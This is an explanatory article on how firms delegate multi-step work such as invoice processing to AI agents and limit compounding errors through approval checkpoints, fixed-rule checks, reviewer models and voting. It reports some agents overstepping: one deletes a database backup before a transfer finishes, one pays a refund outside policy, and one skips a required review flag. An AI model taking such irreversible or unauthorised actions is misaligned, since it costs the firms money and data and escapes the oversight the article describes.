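# Delegating business tasks to AI: how organisations keep errors from building up

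## What businesses delegate to AI, and how one error becomes many

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it the authority to carry out the task, while a person or organisation stays accountable for the result. Businesses now delegate multi-step jobs such as processing invoices, answering customers and updating records. Older office software followed rules that a programmer had written in advance, but current AI systems take instructions in ordinary language. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such delegation fails, points out that these instructions are often vague. The system therefore has to make many decisions itself.

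### Drafting and acting

Much of the AI in offices only drafts. A chatbot writes a reply to a supplier, an employee reads it, corrects a figure and sends it. A wrong figure goes no further than the screen, provided that the employee notices it. (Not everyone looks. In the survey behind Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 45% of managers believed that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable.)

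An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. If the chatbot has access to the mail system, it can send the reply itself, even when the reply contains a wrong figure. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes conventional AI systems, which make recommendations for people to act on, from agents, which make purchases, send communications or modify systems directly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) gave respondents to a survey for the consultancy McKinsey a definition under which agents can also plan several steps of a job and carry them out without help.

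The same AI model can fall on either side of this line, depending on its authority, meaning what the organisation's software lets it read, change, spend or send, and what the organisation's rules permit. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes responsibility, accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and a way to establish trust between the parties. It excludes both trivial jobs that an ordinary subroutine could do and fully autonomous agents that pursue any sub-goals they choose without checks. Business delegation falls between these extremes. Including accountability in the definition is awkward, because a firm can give an agent the authority to pay a bill but can hardly hold it accountable for paying the wrong one. The definition used here therefore leaves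 a person or organisation answerable.

A workflow is a sequence of steps that together complete a job, some done by AI and some by people or ordinary software. A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where work stops until a person or a program has checked it. A reversible action is one whose effects the organisation can fully undo at acceptable cost. Drafting a payment is reversible because the organisation can delete the draft at no cost. Sending a payment to a stranger's bank account may not be, because recovering the money may take weeks or fail.

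### How much firms delegate

Large companies are more likely than smaller ones to have moved beyond trials of AI agents. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above a billion dollars said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The shares for individual functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a summary of the same survey, gives 12% of all respondents for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

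These figures count agents but don't directly measure unsupervised action. The January 2026 edition of Deloitte's survey, conducted in August and September 2025, found that 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately and 74% expected to do so within two years. The newer edition, Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, polled 3,500 senior leaders and asked specifically about approval. Of these leaders, 40% said their AI is allowed, at least to a moderate degree, to decide or act before a person approves, and 23% said it was still unclear who would answer for a bad outcome. ioplus' *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reported on that edition in early November.

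The survey that Help Net Security describes produced higher figures than Deloitte's 40%. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers about five categories of AI. For each category, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems can either work within set rules without routine human checks or complete a process without any human approval. The survey counts these two rather different degrees of freedom together. It also covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and one of its five categories is robotic process automation, much of which is older, rule-following software. The gap between the surveys' figures and Deloitte's therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

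These figures may be too high, because McKinsey and Deloitte sell advice on adopting AI and all the figures come from managers describing their own firms. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports on a working paper circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, which drew on almost 6,000 executives in four countries. It found 69% of firms using AI of any kind, while McKinsey's comparable figure is close to 90%. Diario TI warns that the two studies differ in method and population, so the gap is weak evidence, but it is consistent with consultancies' surveys reaching firms that are keener on AI. Even allowing for considerable overstatement, a large minority of big companies let AI systems act on their own in some part of the business.

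### An invoice workflow

Consider an invented firm that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and has an agent handle them. All figures about this firm are illustrative. Each invoice passes through ten steps:

1. read the supplier's name, the amount and the due date from the document;
2. find the supplier in the firm's records;
3. check that the invoice is not a duplicate;
4. match it to a purchase order;
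5. compare it with the record of what arrived;
6. check the tax and the total;
7. assign the cost to an account;
8. schedule the payment;
9. pay;
10. post the payment to the ledger, the firm's permanent record of its accounts.

Suppose that the agent gets each step right with probability $a$, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that nobody repairs errors. The probability that all $n$ steps of a job succeed is then $a^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, all ten steps succeed 90.4% of the time, so about 96 of the 1,000 invoices each month contain at least one wrong step. With 95% accuracy, all ten steps succeed only 59.9% of the time, and about 401 invoices a month contain at least one wrong step.

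| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps succeed | Faulty invoices per 1,000 (illustrative) | All 100 steps succeed | Job length at which success is a coin-toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 401 | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90.4% | 96 | 36.6% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 10 | 90.5% | about 693 steps |

The last column rearranges the formula to show how many steps, $H$, a job can have before the chance of completing it drops to a chosen level $s$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on how well language models carry out long tasks, gives this length as $H = \ln s / \ln a$ under the assumptions above. When accuracy per step is already high, small improvements increase $H$ greatly. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable job about ten times as long, because the error rate falls to a tenth.

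Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic in *The Six Sigma Agent* to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 100-step task correctly 36.6% of the time, so they argue that better models alone will not make agents dependable enough for large firms. They propose that several models do each step and vote on the result. They work for Lyzr, a vendor in this market, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The calculations in both papers are correct, but the papers differ on how quickly per-step accuracy will rise and whether a business can wait for it.

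The formula leaves out severity. An invoice booked to the wrong cost account and an invoice paid to the wrong company each count as one faulty invoice, but most firms would accept dozens of the first kind to avoid one of the second.

The estimate also depends on three assumptions, and the result can change if any of them is wrong. One is that errors are independent. At 99% accuracy, the agent makes about 100 errors a month across 10,000 steps, and if these fall at random they affect about 96 invoices. If they cluster, for example because one blurred scan causes errors in five steps in a row, the same 100 errors might affect only 20 invoices, with five errors in each. Another assumption is that accuracy stays constant. If it starts at 99% and falls by half a percentage point with each step of the job, only 72% of invoices would be free of errors, leaving about 282 faulty ones.

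Later steps can catch earlier mistakes. Step 5, the comparison with what arrived, might well expose a quantity misread in step 1. If later steps correct half of all earlier mistakes, the effective accuracy rises to 99.5% and the number of faulty invoices drops from 96 to about 49.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* treats the formula only as a starting point, because the models it tested did not stay equally accurate throughout and could sometimes correct themselves. Experiments are needed to measure how far real agents depart from the formula. In one such experiment, DELEGATE-52, models repeatedly edit documents and then undo the edits.

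### Four ways an error grows

The formula describes mistakes within a single invoice. A compounding error, one whose harm grows because later steps, records or cases build on it, can also spread in other ways.

One error can spread through all the later steps of a job. If an agent misreads an amount of 1,450 as 14,500, every later step may work correctly on the wrong number until the firm pays ten times what it owes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs of agents working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and found many failures of this kind. In one case, an operating system refused a command for lack of permission, and the agent missed the refusal and kept issuing commands that depended on the refused one. In another, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished,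 so a failed transfer would have left no way to recover the data. If the agent had finished the transfer first, a failure would only have caused a delay.

Stored records carry an error from one job into the next. Suppose the agent, while handling a March invoice, overwrites a supplier's bank details with those of another company that has a similar name. It may then complete all ten steps of the April invoice correctly and still pay the wrong company. Counting mistakes per invoice will not reveal the cause, because the agent made no mistake in April. This is a silent error, meaning that the output looks normal and triggers no alert. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which somebody renames columns in a database, the agent keeps working from its outdated picture of the structure, and some of its queries return wrong results without an error message.

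Errors can also multiply through repetition, without one case influencing another, when an agent adopts a wrong rule and applies it consistently. If it treats every foreign invoice as tax-free, and 200 of the firm's 1,000 monthly invoices come from abroad, that one misunderstanding may produce 200 faulty invoices. Such misunderstandings arise easily. An agent in Wang and colleagues' catalogue had to list "churned" users, meaning customers who had left, but nobody had told it how the company defined the term. It counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, which was not the company's definition. This mistake spoils one list in a one-off query, but it would spoil every edition of a standing monthly report. A reviewer who finds one case of a wrong rule has in effect found them all, and a single correction prevents more, whereas 200 unrelated errors have to be found one by one.

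Errors also pass from one agent to another. Suppose the firm has one agent read invoices and a second pay them. The paying agent receives only the extracted data and never sees the coffee stain over the third digit, so it has no reason to question what it receives. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation to agents on the transfer of duties in contract law. It allows an agent to pass part of its authority to another agent, and therefore includes a form of delegation that can be passed on only a fixed number of times. Patel and colleagues cite research on more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which errors spreading along chains of agents were one of the recurring problems. Most companies have not yet faced this problem at scale. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of over 500 American business and IT leaders, 15% had scaled the use of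 coordinated agents across departments.

### Four views on control

People who write about governing such workflows tend to favour one of four remedies. Supporters of human approval want a person to sign off at set checkpoints, especially before payments. Supporters of automatic checks want software to test the work as it proceeds, using fixed rules or a second AI model, because they doubt that anyone will carefully read 10,000 steps a month. Others expect some errors to get past both kinds of reviewer, so they would limit the agent's authority and keep its actions reversible, so that mistakes are still easy to undo a month later. The fourth remedy is staged trust, which means widening an agent's authority gradually as evidence of its reliability accumulates, and narrowing it when the evidence worsens.

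Most firms would use several remedies, but money and attention are limited, and where to spend them depends largely on matters of fact. If agents repair most of their own mistakes, frequent checkpoints take more money and attention than they save. If a tired reviewer and a second AI model overlook the same invoices, using both adds little. It also matters how many business actions a firm can actually undo, and whether a clean record on small invoices predicts accuracy on large ones. Reported business failures offer evidence about which of the four routes does the most damage in practice. Another question is who answers for the result when the agent gets it wrong. Nearly a quarter of the leaders in Deloitte's newer survey could not settle this for their own companies.

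## The case for human approval at set points

Supporters of human approval worry about cases like one described by ITWeb, a business technology site, in which an AI agent handles a customer's refund alone. It reads the complaint, interprets the returns policy, pays the refund and closes the case within seconds. The finance department later finds that the refund window had closed and that the customer never sent the item back. If the agent had recommended the refund instead of paying it, somebody could have stopped it.

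A reviewer often knows things that appear in none of the documents the agent can read. A clerk at the invented invoice firm, for example, may remember that half of a delivery went back last week. A reviewer can also reject the agent's interpretation of an instruction. ITWeb gives the example of "Resolve customer complaints quickly", which sounds clear but leaves the agent to decide whether to explain the policy, offer a replacement or pay a refund. If the agent proposes a refund, a manager can reject it before any money moves.

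Human approval also means that a person can answer for the decision afterwards, although legal liability is a separate matter. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government guide for organisations that use agents, holds that people must remain accountable for what agents do and recommends checkpoints where a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. In May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published joint guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to CyberScoop, the guidance also calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and for the system's designers, rather than the agent, to decide which actions those are. This makes sense because an agent that has misjudged a payment may also misjudge whether the payment needs approval.

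Agreement among public bodies is only weak evidence that approval works. IMDA compiled its framework from the current practices of government agencies and companies, then revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework therefore reflects what experienced organisations consider sensible, but it doesn't measure whether approval reduces errors.

### Forms of approval

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as when a payment exceeds a preset amount. At the loosest level, it needs no approval, though the organisation may audit its actions afterwards. Organisations can also approve a plan before the agent starts, or require two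 people to approve an action.

These forms of approval take very different amounts of staff time. In the table's illustrative example, each check takes three minutes and 100 of the firm's 1,000 monthly invoices exceed €5,000.

| Form | At the invoice firm | Staff time per month | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A clerk confirms all ten steps of every invoice | 500 hours | Errors that a tired clerk waves through |
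| Approval of a plan | A manager reads the agent's rules on tax, matching and accounts | 1 hour | Slips in carrying out a sound plan |
| Approval above a threshold | A clerk approves the 100 largest invoices | 5 hours | Small errors that add up |
| Dual approval | Two people separately approve those 100 invoices | 10 hours | Errors that both people overlook |
| Sample review afterwards | A clerk checks 50 paid invoices chosen at random | 2.5 hours | Rare errors |

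Approving each action would take about three full-time employees, who would probably cost more than the agent saves. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

Approving a plan before work starts takes little effort and is a good way to catch wrong rules. A manager who notices the mistaken tax rule for foreign invoices can correct it before the agent applies it to any of them. But the manager cannot catch a misread digit, because the agent has not yet read any invoices.

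A money threshold focuses human approval on the cases where an error would cost most. ITWeb warns that many small refunds can still add up to a substantial loss, so a firm also needs to watch the running total. The threshold can also fail when the agent supplies the invoice amount. If it reads 14,500 as 1,450, the invoice drops below the €5,000 threshold and no clerk sees it. Some risky actions involve no amount. Changing a supplier's bank details, for example, can misdirect every later payment, so a firm should require approval for certain types of action as well as for large sums.

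Dual approval adds most when the two people work separately. A second reviewer who can see the first signature may look less carefully.

Random sampling finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose 96 of the 1,000 invoices are faulty, as in the earlier calculation with 99% accuracy per step, and the clerk recognises every faulty invoice in the sample. A sample of 50 will then contain about five faulty invoices on average, and the chance that it contains at least one exceeds 99%. If only one invoice in the month is faulty, the chance of finding it is 5%. A sample therefore gives a useful estimate of the agent's error rate but little protection against a single disastrous payment, because the clerk will probably miss it and the money will already have left the bank.

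### What the reviewer needs to see

ITWeb argues that a reviewer needs to see the proposed action, the evidence for it and any relevant exceptions. Without this information, approval can become a routine click that adds delay but no real oversight. For example, a clerk who is asked only to approve or reject a €14,500 payment to a named supplier cannot tell from the message alone whether the amount is right.

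For the invoice firm, a useful approval screen would show:

- the scanned invoice next to the amount, supplier and due date that the agent extracted from it;
- the purchase order and the record of what arrived;
- the bank account that will receive the money, with the date of any recent change;
- anything that the agent could not match or had to guess.

The scanned document matters more than the agent's summary. If the agent has misread the amount, its summary will repeat the error, and a clerk who reads only the summary will see no inconsistency.

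Reviewers also need the skill and authority to object. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, governance specialists said that oversight depends on people with enough AI literacy, training and authority to recognise when something might be wrong. They also cautioned against relying on oversight to manage every risk.

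An agent that performs well can make the reviewer's job harder. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, describes automation bias as a tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. A clerk who has approved 400 correct invoices has little reason to expect an error in the next one. IMDA therefore suggests that organisations monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. If a clerk approves each invoice in four seconds, the firm can be fairly sure that nobody is comparing it with the scan. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers miss in practice.

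### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the companies that build such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

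- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene and that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

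The European Commission's text of *Article 26*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, applies to deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. IAPP reports that teams often assume an organisational chart satisfies the duty to assign oversight.

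Most routine office automation falls outside these duties. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the high-risk category covers only specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Neither invoice processing nor general record-keeping appears on the list, which is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

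Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. A system meant to score individuals' creditworthiness is in the high-risk category, but an agent that checks the creditworthiness of companies is not. The European Commission's *Employment*, a collection of examples, places desk booking, travel planning and parcel tracking outside the employment category, while a system that assigns shifts according to workers' punctuality and ratings falls inside it. The invoice firm could enter this category by accident if it used an AI system to judge individual clerks by their approval times. That system might well count as high-risk even though the invoice agent does not.

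A firm cannot escape the category by adding an approval step. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose. Narrow procedural tasks within the listed areas, such as sorting documents or detecting duplicates, are exempt as long as the system doesn't profile people. But the Commission assesses linked agents as a whole, so a firm cannot split a hiring decision into narrow tasks and claim the exemption for each.

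The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026, so a system outside the high-risk category may still have other duties. For the invoice firm, though, human approval is a business decision, and it has to decide how much is worth paying for.

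### How often to check

Frequent checks take up staff time, while infrequent checks let an error spoil more work before anyone finds it. A simple model balances the two costs. Suppose that:

- a check takes $c$ minutes and finds every error;
- each step goes wrong with probability $e$;
- after an error, each affected step takes $r$ minutes to redo;
- a check takes place every $k$ steps.

Spread over $k$ steps, the check costs $c/k$ minutes per step. An error is equally likely to occur anywhere between two checks, so on average it affects about $k/2$ steps before the next check and costs $rk/2$ minutes to repair. Since errors occur at rate $e$ per step, the expected repair cost is $erk/2$ minutes per step. The total cost per step is

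$$C(k) = \frac{c}{k} + \frac{erk}{2}.$$

To find the minimum, set the derivative $-c/k^2 + er/2$ to zero, which gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{er}}.$$

With a three-minute check, a 1% error rate and six minutes to redo a step, $k$ is 10. If the error rate rises to 4%, $k$ falls to 5. Because of the square root, quadrupling the error rate only doubles the number of checks needed.

| Interval between checks | Minutes per step at 1% errors (illustrative) | Minutes per step at 4% errors (illustrative) |
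|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.03 | 3.12 |
| 5 steps | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 10 steps | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 20 steps | 0.75 | 2.55 |

At a 1% error rate, the invoice firm should therefore check once per ten-step invoice. Over 10,000 steps a month, this takes 50 hours of checking and 50 hours of repairs. Checking after every step would take about 505 hours in total.

The firm doesn't need to know its error rate precisely, because an interval half or twice the ideal length raises the total time spent on checks and repairs by only 25%. If the firm assumes 1% errors when the true rate is 4%, it will check every ten steps instead of every five and spend 1.5 minutes per step instead of 1.2. The formula becomes less accurate when several errors are likely between checks, because it counts the overlapping repairs twice.

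John W. Young derived a formula of the same form for a different problem. Long computations sometimes crash, so operators save the state of the program at intervals and restart from the last saved point. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), sought the interval that would waste the least computer time. If saving takes $T_s$ and the average time between failures is $T_f$, the best interval is approximately

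$$T_c = \sqrt{2T_sT_f}.$$

At a computer installation that Young knew, saving took 15 seconds and failures occurred 14.72 hours apart on average, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have used Young's formula for fifty years. Daly later added the time needed to restart, according to *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), a summary of Daly's paper. In Young's example, a ten-minute restart would lengthen the interval by only about seven seconds.

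Young's formula gives the same answer for the invoice example. Suppose each step takes six minutes to do and six to redo. A 1% error rate then means one error every 600 minutes of work on average. If a check takes three minutes, the formula gives a checking interval of $\sqrt{2 \times 3 \times 600} = 60$ minutes, or ten steps.

Young, however, assumes that operators notice a failure almost as soon as it happens, as they would with a crash. The computer then loses the work done since the last save. A silent error in an invoice does not stop the agent, so the firm loses the work done between the error and the next check. Both losses average half an interval, which is why the formulas match. But saving a copy of the work would not reveal a silent error, and the copy would contain the error too. A checkpoint in a business workflow therefore has to include an inspection.

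Reviewers also miss things. Suppose each check has the same chance $q$ of catching any error present, including those that earlier checks missed. The best interval is then $\sqrt{c/(er(1/q - 1/2))}$. If $q$ is one half, the firm should check about every six steps instead of every ten. Even this may be optimistic, because a reviewer who has overlooked an error once may well overlook it again.

Both models also treat errors as random. Young remarked that failures tend to cluster in practice, because people wrongly think they have fixed the cause. The same could easily happen after someone corrects an agent's instructions.

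### Checks before irreversible steps

The formula assumes that the firm can repair any error by redoing the affected steps, which is not true when the firm cannot recover a payment. The formula also gives how often to check, but not where. With an interval of ten steps, the firm could check each invoice after step 10, although the agent has already paid it at step 9. A check just before step 9 takes the same three minutes and can still prevent a wrong payment.

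A more accurate agent makes this problem worse. If the error rate fell to one in 10,000 steps, the formula would give an interval of 100 steps, or one check for every ten invoices. That interval would suit work the firm can redo, but nine out of ten payments would go out unchecked. An irreversible step therefore needs its own check beforehand, whatever interval the formula gives for the rest of the workflow.

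The international guidance applies the same principle outside finance. TechInformed reports that the agencies want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, including resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Those logs may be the only records the firm could use to trace an earlier error.

A person does not need to make every such check. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 would go irrecoverably to the wrong account, and that a three-minute check by a clerk costs €2. Without a check, the expected loss is €14.50 on a €14,500 invoice, so checking is worthwhile, but only 50 cents on a €500 invoice. The break-even point is €2,000, or €4,000 if the clerk catches only half of the errors. The figures are illustrative, but this is one way to set a money threshold. A firm that could not survive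 a single large loss should set it lower. Below the threshold, a program can compare the bank details with the supplier's record before each payment at almost no cost.

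## The case for building automatic checks into the workflow

People do not have time to read everything an agent produces, so engineers who favour automatic checks want the workflow to catch most errors and people to review only the cases that fail a test.

Suppose that 96 of the invoice firm's 1,000 monthly invoices are faulty, as before, and that an automatic check catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound invoices. A clerk then reviews the flagged invoices, about 132 in total, which takes 6.6 hours at three minutes each, instead of 50 hours for all 1,000. If the clerk corrects every fault among them, about ten faulty invoices remain. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a check can be worth having even if it misses some errors and raises false alarms.

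In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out that digital equipment constantly loses and flips individual bits, but error correction lets people use it as if this never happened. They think language models can become dependable in the same way. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, the IT services company where most of them work, calls this "reliability through structure".

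### Splitting the work

A model that does a long job in one go must work from everything it has already written, and Meyerson and colleagues argue that its answers become less reliable as this text grows. An agent that does only one step needs little of this text. Small steps also allow software to check the work between them. In the invoice job, testing the amount straight after step 1 can catch a misreading before it affects the payment.

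Splitting a job into smaller parts doesn't always improve accuracy, though. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided a tax job among different numbers of AI agents. The job was to work out the value-added tax on cross-border sales, which meant classifying the goods, finding the country whose tax applies, looking up the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer accounts for it. On 40 synthetic cases, with five attempts at each, a single agent got 72% right, two or three agents got 83%, and five agents with one part each got 77%.

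The lead over the five-way split fell short of the standard Santos had set in advance, so this is only a hint. It is plausible because the five-way split tended to go wrong at the last decision, which depends on all the others.

Santos also planted a correctly formatted false record among the workers' results. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and most where the work was most finely split. Timeouts and tool outages did far less harm, because software can easily detect a missing answer and try again, whereas a false answer in the right format doesn't trigger a retry.

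### Fixed rules

The cheapest automatic check is a fixed rule that ordinary software applies. For example, the lines of an invoice must add up to its total. The invoice must also agree with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, which accountants call a three-way match. Each unit price must be within a set margin of the agreed price, perhaps 5%. If the agent misreads 1,450 as 14,500, the comparison with the order exposes the mistake immediately, and the check stays just as reliable over thousands of invoices.

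The gain is easy to calculate. If a step is right with probability $p$, and a check finds and repairs a share $q$ of the errors, the accuracy of the step becomes

$$p + (1-p)q.$$

With $p$ at 99% and $q$ at 90%, accuracy rises to 99.9%, and the number of faulty invoices falls from 96 to about 10. Santos, who uses this formula, warns that it covers only errors the check can detect. A wrong tax treatment may pass the check if it cites a plausible rule.

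Somebody also has to know which rules a check should apply. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build agents, includes a task in which the model must build a screen that flags faulty supplier invoices. Nobody gives the model the decision rule, and the examples leave out several types of fault, so it has to get the rule from the people who want the screen. The share of faulty invoices caught is scored separately from overall accuracy, because a missed fault is the costly error. A screen that flagged nothing would classify 904 of the firm's 1,000 invoices correctly but miss all 96 faulty ones.

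Rules also go out of date. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent handles a $45,000 consulting invoice. The invoice matches the purchase order, the supplier is on the approved list, and the agent's written procedure requires no further review for amounts below $50,000. But the company has since lowered that limit to $25,000 without updating the procedure. The supplier's record also has a flag requiring the purchasing department to review its invoices, but the agent ignores the flag because the procedure doesn't mention it. An automatic check that used the same outdated limit would also have approved the invoice.

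Many business decisions mix rules with judgement. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) separated the two. Ordinary software checked whether each billing code was valid on the date of treatment, whether the quantity was within the limit and whether any two codes excluded each other. A language model judged only whether the doctor's notes supported the claim, and it had to quote the passage it relied on. The software rejected the judgement if the quotation did not appear word for word in the notes. This design is "fail-closed", meaning that a claim doesn't pass when part of the check fails.

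They ran four models once each on 36 synthetic cases and compared this system with the same models working alone. The checks did not improve overall accuracy. Across the four models, the system matched the reference answer in 111 of 144 results, while the models alone matched it in 118. The system wrongly accepted 6 claims, compared with 16 for the models alone, but most of that improvement came from one model, whose wrong acceptances fell from 14 to 5. Some accuracy was lost because the software rejected correct judgements that lacked a valid quotation. For a firm that can send rejected cases to a clerk, the reduction in wrong acceptances may justify the lower accuracy. The check confirms only that a quotation exists, so a model can still pass it by quoting a real sentence that doesn't support its conclusion.

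### A second model as reviewer

Where no fixed rule exists, a second model can review the first one's work. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *COCO*. When the reviewing model is confident that a step has gone wrong, the software restores the state from before that step, adds the diagnosis and the failed answer to the first model's instructions, and lets that model try again. The software allows only one retry, so the two models can't keep correcting each other endlessly. The reviewer is a different type of model from the one doing the work, in the hope that it will notice different errors.

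Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.5%. Their tests covered arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions, short programs and sentences built from given words, so the result is weak evidence of what to expect with invoices.

To save time, the design lets the main job carry on while the reviewer works, which would also be dangerous in a payment workflow. With a draft report, the software can simply go back if the reviewer finds an error. But an agent paying invoices might send the money before the reviewer had finished, so the firm would have to make step 9 wait for the review.

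### Voting until one answer leads

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so software can ask it several times and compare the answers. Meyerson and colleagues keep asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. With $k = 2$, the software stops if the first two answers match. Otherwise, it continues until one answer leads by two votes.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is independently right with probability $p$. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer now wins. Both sequences are equally long, but the original contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

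$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$ and $k = 2$, the odds in favour of the right answer are $99^2$, or 9,801 to 1. A ten-step invoice job then fails about once in 1,000 runs, compared with 96 times without voting. The software needs 2.04 answers per step on average, so the cost of running the model roughly doubles.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Faulty invoices per 1,000 without voting (illustrative) | With a lead of 2 | With a lead of 3 |
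|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 401 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 651 | 115 | 14 |

These numbers depend heavily on the votes being independent and on the right answer being the more likely one. If a smudge on the scan makes the agent read a 3 as an 8 six times out of ten, voting makes the wrong answer even more likely to be accepted. With $p = 0.4$, the right answer wins 23% of the time at $k = 3$. The firm would have paid at least three times as much for a wrong answer that looks well supported.

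### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves required. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that. The new experiment used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

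They split the job as finely as possible, with one move per agent. Each agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next agent.

Before the full run, they measured how often various models got a single step wrong, and then chose the model with an eye to the expected cost of the whole job. The choice fell on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They also had to choose $k$. For a job of $s$ steps and a target probability $t$ of finishing without an error, the smallest sufficient lead is

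$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(t^{-1/s}-1)}{\ln((1-p)/p)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For this model and a target of 95%, the answer was 3. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the job. At 99% accuracy per answer, the invoice firm would need a lead of 3 for a 95% chance of getting through its 10,000 monthly steps without an error. For a million steps, it would need a lead of 4.

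Before counting votes, the software rejected any answer longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), because so much text for one simple move is usually a sign of faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

It also rejected answers in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. This included any position in which the 20 disks did not each appear exactly once, a check similar to confirming that an invoice adds up. Long answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is where voting is most likely to fail.

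The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each step needed at least three answers, so this took more than 3.1 million calls to the model. According to the paper's analysis, the cost grows only a little faster than the number of steps if each agent handles one step. If each agent handles several, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent, because long answers seldom match. At 95% accuracy per step, for example, two attempts at a ten-step job are both right only 36% of the time.

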